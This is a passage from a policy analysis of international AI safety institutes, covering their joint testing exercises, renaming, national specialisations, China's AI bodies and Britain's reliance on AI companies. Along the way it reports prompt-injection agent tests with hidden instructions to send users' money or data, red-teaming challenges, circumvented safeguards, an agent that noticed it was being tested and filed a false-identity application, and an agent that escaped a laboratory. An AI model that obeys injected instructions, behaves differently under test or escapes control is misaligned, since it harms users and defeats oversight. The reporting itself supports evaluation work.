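| Paris, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards, hacking | 10 |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Not named | Agents: data leaks, fraud, hacking | 9 |

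The first exercise was a trial run to see whether the three governments' institutes would get the same answer. Each ran the same public tests on Meta's open-weight Llama model, and they met weekly to compare results. They knew the tests were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

The American and Singaporean institutes at first reported different scores on a set of school mathematics problems, 96.4 per cent and 89.9 per cent respectively. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams exchanged code and found two causes. Their software extracted the answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

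The reading test produced a larger gap, and this one wasn't a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The Americans had told it to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. A reader could easily have taken these for the scores of three different models. Japan's two very different scores for GLM-5.3 in 2026 show that the problem persists.

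For the second exercise, institutes translated 6,000 prompts into languages including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili to test whether safeguards on subjects such as crime and privacy worked outside English. A second AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on the automatic grader could have overestimated how well its citizens were protected.

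The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language. Some were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a hidden instruction to send somebody the user's money or private data. The larger of the two models passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used conversation instead of tools, the best results reached about 99 per cent.

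These pass rates overstate the danger. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, and on some tasks if it couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed in execution. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate near 46 per cent has a sampling error of about eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little. The gap between the two models was mostly larger than this sampling error.

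The findings about method are firmer. The two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI graders classed the request as harmless. The 2026 manual therefore tells evaluators to check automatic grades against human ones. Some agents also noticed that the test was a simulation. One of them filed an application under a false identity and advised the user to run such "simulations" responsibly.

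In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested whether scores changed when they varied the instructions, the tools and the amount of text the agents could produce. Most of these changes made little difference. One model reached its text limit on 81 per cent of the hard tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model had been using the text on approaches that didn't work. That result may hold only for weaker models. UK AISI has since found that a model's measured ability rises with more computing power.

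### A new name and a new coordinator

The United States was the Network's first chair, but its role shrank after President Trump took office in January 2025. American evaluators contributed analysis to the Paris exercise. Seah and colleagues do not include the United States among the nine participants they list for the Vancouver exercise, although the hacking strand used code written by the American centre. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States as present at the Vancouver meeting, so it had not left the Network.

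In December 2025 the centre, by then called CAISI, hosted the members in San Diego. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported on 8 December, citing a draft document, that the Network was removing "safety" from its name to reflect a "re-focus" of its priorities. The official announcement came the next day.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that "we'll lead from the front". The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. UK AISI later described Britain as coordinator "in 2026", which may mean the role will rotate.

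NIST published the American account in February, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. It says American participation aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and presents the members' consensus as reflecting the centre's own work.

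The British announcement does not mention that the Americans had hosted the meeting or had been the Network's first chair, and the American one leaves out Britain's role as coordinator. Each government presented the Network as evidence of its own leadership, which is some of the clearest competition for prestige in the Network's records. This competition did little harm and had no visible effect on the technical work.

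The best explanation for dropping "safety" is that it kept Washington comfortable; the competition does not explain the change. Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all use the word for their own institutes, and Australia had chosen it only two weeks before the announcement. Britain and the United States had dropped it, so the new name suited the two founders better than it suited half the membership. Without the United States, the Network would have lost its link to the government with the most influence over leading developers. No public document shows that Washington asked for the change, but the order of events is consistent with this explanation. The United States was not listed as taking part in the summer's tests, then hosted the meeting that confirmed a name it could accept.

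Others see a real change in the work. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name. Some evidence supports this. Australia and Canada had led a research agenda on AI-generated content as recently as July 2025, and the announcements that followed don't mention the subject. But the members had concentrated on method since their first exercise, when they tested Llama on school mathematics under the network's old name. That focus explains why they chose the words "measurement, evaluation and science", but not why they couldn't keep "safety" as well.

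A less generous reading is that the Network has lost sight of what its measurements are for. In November 2024 its members agreed on a shared basis for assessing risk. By February 2026 they treated it as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing measured could lead to harm. Without a risk model, a minister cannot tell from a score whether to worry. The manual's omission of safeguards also supports this reading, since safeguards had been the main subject of the Paris exercise.

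That reading goes too far, though. The members' institutes still do safety research at home, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names AI agents as the next subject for joint guidance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), updated in June 2026, credits the Paris exercise to the Network under its new name, which the exercise predates, and still describes the exercise as a test of how well models follow "safety rules".

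### Agreements between pairs of institutes

The closest cooperation has taken place outside the Network. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety. According to a British government text quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the two countries' institutes would build a common approach to testing, explore staff exchanges, and run "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model".

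In November 2024, TIME reported the two institutes' preliminary findings on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both had tested before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software, and found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". Their test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The institutes have continued to work together since both were renamed, and they issued a joint report on Kimi K3 in July 2026, though that model was already available to the public.

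*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, also records British partnerships with Canada and France and an American dialogue with the EU's AI Office about evaluation tools. Araujo and colleagues note that such agreements can cover information from AI companies and even access to their models. They add that companies may not want sensitive data to pass through several jurisdictions, since each new recipient is another possible source of leaks.

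Thurnherr proposes a way for Britain and the United States to decide what to share with the other members of the Network. If sharing something would be useful, they should ask whether it is sensitive company property, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is no, they should share it by default. Testing software, standards, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute fall into this category. If either answer is unclear, they should decide case by case, as with detailed test methods and results on models already released. They should not share early access to models or pre-release test results with the Network, though they might still share them with a particular ally.

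Thurnherr also sees a danger in sharing too much, because institutes that all adopt the same methods will all make the same mistakes. The danger is real, since the Vancouver exercise ran British software and American test code, and the 2026 manual draws chiefly on American draft guidance. In the first exercise, by contrast, the three teams found the fault in their mathematics scores because they had not all done the same thing.

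Almost everything the Network has published belongs in Thurnherr's first group, though members have begun to discuss the rest. The Canadian institute argues in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should disclose enough for readers to understand and trust a result, but withhold dangerous data sets and working methods for defeating safeguards. This advice covers what evaluators should publish and does not entitle any member to another's secrets.

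### Does membership bring rank or access?

The Network has had few enough members for membership to serve as a mark of rank. It had ten members at its launch and the same ten in July 2026. In September 2024 the American secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the last member for the time being. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement of Intent but were not among the ten. The day after that statement, ministers from many more countries, including India, Israel, Indonesia and Nigeria, endorsed a broader text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). None of those four has joined the Network. China is also outside it, and at the launch the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, spoke of making sure that the Chinese Communist Party did not "write the rules of the road".

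Membership does not track technical strength. Kenya had no institute when it joined. India founded one in January 2025 but is still not a member, even though the members chose its New Delhi summit for their next meeting. It is not publicly known whether India asked to join. The wish for an African member and the value of Kenya's languages better explain Kenya's membership. Kenyan experts wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the Vancouver exercise. Germany and Italy lost less by not having their own seats than it might seem, because the EU's AI Office represents them.

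In a report funded by Microsoft, CSIS recommended that new members first show they could contribute, but denied that this would create "an elite club". It also wanted members who contributed more to have more influence, and urged the United States to earn leadership by committing time and money. By that standard, Britain had the better claim by the end of 2025, since it had the largest budget and had helped lead all three exercises.

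Singapore, which has no leading AI developer, ran the leakage and fraud tests for every language in the Vancouver exercise and wrote the guides that the other members used for grading. This work earned it the kind of standing that MacDonald and Parent distinguish from mere membership. Other members advertise their contributions too. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the office was one of only three to run the hacking tests, and praises its "deep technical expertise".

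Joining the network has given members resources that a small institute could not have assembled alone: thousands of translated prompts, a French set of hacking questions, and help from native speakers whom no single institute employs. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the result as the beginning of a common approach to testing safety in many languages.

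No public evidence suggests that any member has gained early access to a frontier model by joining. The named models in the joint exercises all had open weights, so any government could have downloaded them. In 2026, allied governments did not know whether they qualified for the White House's early-access scheme. That September, even Britain, the Network's coordinator, briefly lost early access to new American models.

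## How do other states, including China, seek recognition?

Most governments with AI safety institutes cannot match Britain's budget or its early access to frontier models, so they have little chance of leading in testing them. Several have specialised instead. Singapore brings testers together and tests models in Asian languages, and Japan turns test results into guidance for companies. China has one association for dealing with foreign institutes and a larger organisation that offers training and technology to developing countries.

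Institutes also have good reasons to specialise that are unrelated to prestige. A small institute does more good by working in a neglected area than by repeating tests Britain has already run. A speciality is evidence of competition for recognition only if the government presents it as a claim to rank, or if the work would make little sense without a foreign audience.

| Jurisdiction | Speciality | Recent example | Name and purpose since January 2025 |
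|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Convening; testing in several languages | Data-leak challenge covering 14 countries | Same name; more work on AI agents and data leaks |
| Japan | Guidance and testing methods | Advice to companies on which software flaws to fix first | Same name; runs tests that others wrote |
| South Korea | AI agents | Data-leak test with Singapore | Same name |
| Canada | How evaluators grade and report | Study of AI graders with Singapore | Same name |
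| France | Coordinating existing state bodies | French hacking questions for a joint test | New institute built on an evaluation centre |
| India | AI for developing countries | AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | New hub for existing institutions |

### Singapore

Two bodies run Singapore's institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is responsible for the digital economy, sets policy and represents the institute abroad. The Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, leads the technical work. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the centre's objectives include training 100 researchers, developing market-ready products and strengthening "Singapore's status as a trusted hub in the digital economy". Few governments say so plainly that they want status. Singapore's aim is also partly commercial, since companies prefer to do business where customers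 trust digital services.

The institute is best known for its work on language. In late 2024, IMDA ran a challenge in which more than 350 people from nine countries tried to make four language models produce stereotypes, in English and regional languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* calls it the "world's first-ever" challenge of its kind focused on the Asia-Pacific region.

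In the 2026 challenge, participants from 14 countries tried to make AI apps leak private data. A summary published with the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the apps behaved inconsistently and protected data inadequately across languages. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) warns that attackers might get past guardrails more easily in some regional languages.

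Singapore's institute still tests AI for biased or culturally insensitive answers, a subject that Britain and the United States have dropped. It also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI or let it do too much of their thinking. Singapore has several official languages, which gives it domestic reasons to do this work. But it would not need participants from 14 countries to protect its own residents, so the scale of its testing challenges is consistent with a wish for regional influence.

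Singapore has also worked with Japan to translate local safety tests, with Canada to check whether AI graders are consistent across languages, and with South Korea to test agents. Its partners for the 2026 challenge included the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Neither China nor India belongs to the Network, so Singapore can bring together people who do not meet there. The American centre would find that role difficult because its mission includes assessing adversaries' AI.

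Singapore is also trying to turn its methods into an international standard. w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* describes a proposal, called "a first in the world", for a common way to test generative AI. The proposal builds on toolkits that IMDA had already built, so if other countries adopted it, companies using those toolkits would have less to change. Adoption would be much better evidence of recognition than the announcement, because it would require other countries' agreement.

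Singapore has received some outside recognition, at least in words. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026), a panel moderator who was an adviser to the International AI Safety Report told the minister that Singapore had been "at the forefront of AI governance". Introductions of ministers tend to be generous, so the many governments that have tested models with Singapore are stronger evidence of recognition.

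### Japan and South Korea

Japan's institute specialises in guidance and testing methods. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues contrasted the "light-touch" procedures that Japan and the United States were developing with the EU's standards, which feed into regulation. "Light-touch" still describes Japan's approach fairly well. When its institute tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 2026, it used an American university's test and added advice on how companies could decide which software flaws to fix first.

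The Japanese government has done little to present this as a sign of national rank. That choice makes sense for a country whose companies mostly need to use powerful models safely. Japan gained more credibility from its corrected test of GLM-5.3 than it would have from claiming to lead.

South Korea's speciality is less distinct, but its recent work with Singapore deals with AI agents. The two countries' institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work, and checked whether they finished the tasks and whether they leaked data. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle information. For example, an agent might process a refund properly but include another customer's address in its reply.

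With 12 tasks, one extra failure changes the score by about eight percentage points, so the test is better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring how common it is. Its usefulness doesn't depend on who built the model, and it offers little basis for comparing countries.

### Canada, France and India

Canada announced its institute in a speech about securing the country's "AI advantage", but the institute's work is less competitive than the speech. Its study with Singapore examined whether AI models that grade other models' answers are consistent across languages, which matters because the Network's joint tests had found such graders too lenient. The Canadian institute has also published advice on how much evaluators should disclose. Both projects improve other institutes' results, though this kind of work rarely attracts publicity.

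France has taken on a wider role. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) coordinates existing bodies under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry, so its mandate combines security with industrial policy. Unlike most of the countries here, France also has a well-known AI developer, Mistral, so it can seek recognition for its models as well as its tests. INESIA supplied French-language hacking questions for a joint exercise, but the government drew far more attention by hosting the 2025 summit.

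India's institute is also a hub. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) observe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. According to Araujo and colleagues, the debate in India before the announcement dealt mainly with health, education and agriculture. India seeks recognition as a voice for developing countries, most visibly by hosting the AI Impact Summit, so it competes with China for the same audience.

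Australia and Canada jointly led research on AI-generated content. Kenya contributes knowledge of languages and fraud that richer members lack. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, so companies have to take its standards more seriously than advice from a body that relies on voluntary access.

Six of these institutes (Australia's, Canada's, India's, Japan's, Singapore's and South Korea's) still have "safety" in their names. The word may be more useful to them now that the two founders have dropped it, although keeping an existing name is also the easiest option.

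### Testing models or helping companies

The British and American institutes mainly test models, while several others also help domestic companies use AI or sell it abroad. Singapore does so most openly through its Digital Trust Centre, which encourages universities and companies to develop products together and gives businesses a place to test technology for sharing data safely. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that some critics accused the first institutes of neglecting competitiveness. Singapore's mandate addresses that criticism by combining safety with support for business.

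A government that wants its companies to adopt AI has a reason to want its safety institute to test for everyday failures more than for rare catastrophes. Companies that buy AI models want to know whether an agent will leak customers' data or work poorly in Malay, and they have less use for a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon. This economic motive is enough to explain much of the work in Singapore and Japan, even if prestige played no part.

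Most of these countries do not build the strongest models, which gives them some freedom to publish unfavorable findings about them. A finding that an American or Chinese model leaks data does little harm to a Singaporean company that can switch to another supplier. It would be more awkward for France to publish a similar finding about Mistral.

### China's association

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* records that the official list of events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

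"Network" is also the more accurate word. The association brings together Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several other bodies, including two linked to the industry ministry. It does not test frontier models itself, although some members do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. An official from China's main planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it, but its relationship with the state was unclear. The British institute, by contrast, belongs to a ministry, employs its own researchers and tests models.

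Competition within China helps explain this design. Singer and colleagues report that after Chinese experts discussed founding an institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to bid for the role, and several claimed it on their websites. A coalition let the government avoid choosing among them. It also gave prominent experts more visibility abroad without requiring Chinese developers to submit their models to a new tester.

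Many of those experts seem sincerely worried. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions. On this reading, Beijing wanted to join the group of countries with institutes, which is easier than gaining high standing within it.

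The launch in Paris and the English-only website support that reading. If no other government had been watching, China would have had little use for the association in this form. Britain's institute would still have had models to test without a foreign audience, so that audience explains less of its mandate than of the association's. The association is also useful to foreign governments that want to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts, because it gives them somebody to contact.

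So far the association has produced mostly documents and meetings. Its founding text calls for a global safety framework that combines the UN with cooperation among institutes, and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might cause a catastrophe. In July 2025, at Shanghai's World AI Conference, it hosted what Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls the conference's first plenary on AI safety. It also reissued safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, but DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, was missing the second time.

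In July 2026 the association held a closed meeting on evaluation and standards. More than 70 people took part, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account by the Institute for AI International Governance, a Tsinghua body that helped host the meeting. Yao named three dangers from frontier AI (misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion") and argued that open methods and reproducible tests would build trust. The account lists the speakers' subjects but gives no test results.

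### Who tests models in China

Chinese evaluators do publish results outside the association. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risks, with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran the tests with Inspect, the British testing software, and covered dangers that Chinese work had largely neglected, such as strategic deception. AI Frontiers called this a significant step but judged the field far less mature in China than in Britain and the United States.

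The government has since become more involved. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have started a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for Chinese companies to register for assessments by CAICT, a research academy that belongs to the association. Both efforts look more like attempts to help and supervise domestic industry than to impress foreign governments.

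*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Alvin Wang Graylin, Paul Triolo and colleagues, gives differing impressions from experts who visited the Shanghai conference. Triolo argues that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He saw a division of labour in which Shanghai built the tools for testing and researchers in Beijing worked out which risks to test for. Graylin found that Chinese developers treated safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still cared most about politically sensitive content.

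Triolo and Graylin can both be right, because Triolo was describing research institutions and Graylin was describing companies and officials. The gap between these groups is the main weakness of the Chinese system. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' models. No Chinese body yet combines technical skill, independence and a right of access.

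### An offer to developing countries

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed such a body a year earlier. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. No major Western democracy joined.

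President Xi Jinping presented the organisation the next day. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and access to an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If a hundred developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. That could help a small regulator, but it would not give most countries their own testers of frontier AI.

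The organisation's announced programme is mainly about helping countries obtain and use AI, so it is very different from an AI safety institute. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. That has not clearly happened. CnAISDA held its meeting on evaluation two days after the signing and still describes itself as representing China in dealings with foreign institutes.

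### Rivalry or contribution?

Many foreign analysts see the organisation as a bid for leadership. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that China wants it to counterbalance American influence over global rules. Xi gave this view some support when he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, since the complaint fits American export controls. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the organisation a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to adopt Chinese technology.

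Schaefer also doubts it will succeed without a wider range of members, since China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology have not done especially well. But she finds this offer more attractive than most. Many governments cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules written by institutions they did not help to build.

Chinese accounts stress China's contribution. *From solo to symphony* (2026), published in the state magazine *China Today*, presents the organisation as the institution that grew out of China's proposals. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes an effort to make AI a public good for all countries. It quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calling the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier initiative and saying that every nation needed a seat at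 the table.

These Chinese accounts also include claims about China's rank. Xinhua calls China "a global leader in AI development", uses the word "first" in its headline and quotes the president of Kazakhstan praising China's leadership. Britain did much the same in 2023, when it announced the world's first AI safety institute and filled a press release with foreign praise. Both governments wanted recognition for something that could also be useful.

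There is demand for what China is offering. Earlier in July 2026, UN members met in Geneva for their first dedicated discussion of AI governance. Graylin reports that among the more than 1,500 submissions, most groups outside government put safety first, while governments prioritised building their own capacity. WAICO addresses that priority, whereas the Network of institutes mainly offers better ways to measure models. Graylin concludes that the rival reading is right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's programme could still complement the UN's.

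Exports are another plausible motive. Graylin found that Chinese developers earn little at home from text and general-assistant services and increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth. Officials who learn to use Chinese models may later buy them. Such sales would benefit China even if no government admired it more.

The organisation's first work programme will help to separate these motives. The case for a real contribution will be much stronger if it teaches officials to test any model, including Chinese ones, and publishes what they find. If it teaches them only to use Chinese products, exports and influence will be the more likely motives. China's openness also has limits. In October 2026 AsiaOne reported that Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, although the proposal exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

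Competition for recognition may also have made China take safety more seriously. In the DigiChina collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says Xi's speech was the first time he is known to have spoken specifically about losing control of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has realised that it cannot credibly claim global leadership without addressing risks that worry other countries. Giving a speech takes little effort, but Chinese safety researchers can cite this one when they ask their government to do more.

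### Contact between American and Chinese testers

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that such talks would help Washington learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a September proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

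Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council to an "AI Dialogue". Neither statement mentions the American centre or CnAISDA.

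The clearest promise concerning testers came on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same account, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. No public evidence shows that the dialogue has yet led to a joint test or regular meetings between government evaluators.

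Most of the known contact has taken place outside the dialogue. Members of British, American, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations attended CnAISDA's July meeting, before the two presidents had set up the dialogue. The Shanghai laboratory uses Inspect, so Chinese and British evaluators share some tools without any agreement between their governments. American law makes closer work harder. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist. The listing does not ban non-commercial discussions, but it makes American researchers more cautious about them.

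Testers could start modestly by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. If an agent escapes from a laboratory and attacks a company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, officials need to know whether this is serious enough to report to the other country. Graylin describes a proposal at the Shanghai conference for a common list of incident types and thresholds, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced the risk of clashes at sea between the American and Soviet navies. Testers could help write such a list without revealing how to break a model's safeguards or settling which country leads in AI.

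## Can an institute be credible while its government seeks investment from the companies it tests?

Such an institute can be credible, but outsiders have to take much on trust. No public evidence shows that the British or American institute has softened a finding to protect an investment or a partnership. However, outsiders cannot read the drafts or the full agreements with companies, so a quiet change to a report would probably stay hidden. Dependence on the companies has affected British law more visibly. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing of frontier models because a law might lead Britain to lose access to them.

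### How a deal could soften a finding

The danger builds up in five steps:

1. The institute needs models before their release, ideally without safeguards.
2. Companies choose whether to supply them.
3. The government wants the same companies to open offices, build data centres and provide services.
4. An unwelcome finding could therefore cost the institute its next model and the government an investment.
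5. Officials who foresee this may delay the report, choose milder words or test something less awkward.

A government's pursuit of investment can soften an institute's report even if nobody makes a threat and every measurement is correct. In an invented example, evaluators attack a model's safeguards ten times and get through three times. They could open their report with "safeguards failed in three of ten attacks" or with "safeguards stopped most attacks". If a minister planned to announce a data centre with the developer that week, the milder opening would cause less trouble.

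The most direct proof that an institute softened a report would be an earlier draft containing a finding that was removed, for no technical reason, after a company or an investment official read it. A former evaluator's testimony would also help. Without such evidence, researchers could compare how quickly the institute published equally serious findings about companies that were and were not negotiating with its government.

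No evidence of these kinds is public, but that is only mildly reassuring. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an institute has softened a finding, and a 20 per cent chance that this would become public if it had happened. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate that it happened only to 44 per cent.

UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 shows how hard it is to judge emphasis. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that safeguards improved, but also the less welcome finding that protection varied between companies. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan linked the findings to unlocking AI's benefits for growth.

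The report did not name the companies with the weakest protection. Naming them would have embarrassed the companies and helped criminals, so a security motive explains the omission at least as well as a commercial one.

### What Britain wants from the companies

In February 2025, Britain announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day it renamed its institute. The government credited its new Sovereign AI unit with the agreement. The two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. The government also promised to seek further agreements with leading AI companies to raise productivity and growth.

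Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in one statement that Anthropic would keep working with the institute on evaluation and that he hoped the company's assistant, Claude, could help government agencies. The announcement mentions no investment and no promise about test results, but Anthropic was now a possible supplier to the government that tested its models.

The government then signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 that covered possible investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with the institute. That September, during President Trump's state visit, Microsoft promised to invest $30 billion in Britain over four years. That averages $7.5 billion a year, more than 90 times the institute's annual budget of around $80 million.

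The UK government had set out its economic aims in January 2025, when it responded to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. It accepted the plan's recommendation to expand the country's public computing capacity at least twentyfold. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor, within days of winning the 2024 election.

Clifford has since taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In her September 2026 letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information. The appointment shows how closely the people behind British growth policy are connected to a company that the institute tests. It is not evidence that anyone softened a finding, because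 ARIA does not test frontier models for the government.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises the government for concentrating on AI's benefits for growth. However, it credits ministers with important steps on national security, which is the part of AI policy in which the institute works.

### A partner that withheld its models

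The partnership with Anthropic did not guarantee the institute access to Anthropic's models. In September 2026 the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, describing the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

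Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for models to be withheld from UK AISI. According to Kelly, the request affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. An American official said that "they're American companies" and that the government had taken this approach with every new frontier model. The official added that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

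The administration reversed its decision in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on a Telegraph story, describes the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. It gives no reason for the reversal.

Both the loss of access and its return depended on Washington, and no public evidence connects either with a British finding. Britain therefore has to protect its relationships with both American developers and the White House. If its institute embarrassed a developer, the company might withhold its next model, and the White House might ask other companies to do the same. British ministers therefore have reason to be cautious even about a company with no plans to invest in Britain.

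### The law that Britain has not passed

In July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. The campaign group ControlAI reports that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and that the government also promised to give the institute a basis in law.

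No such law has followed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put off the bill as they tried to align with the Trump administration, and in June it reported a further delay of at least a year. More than a year later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that presented itself as a global leader on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go, or even which risks they should cover.

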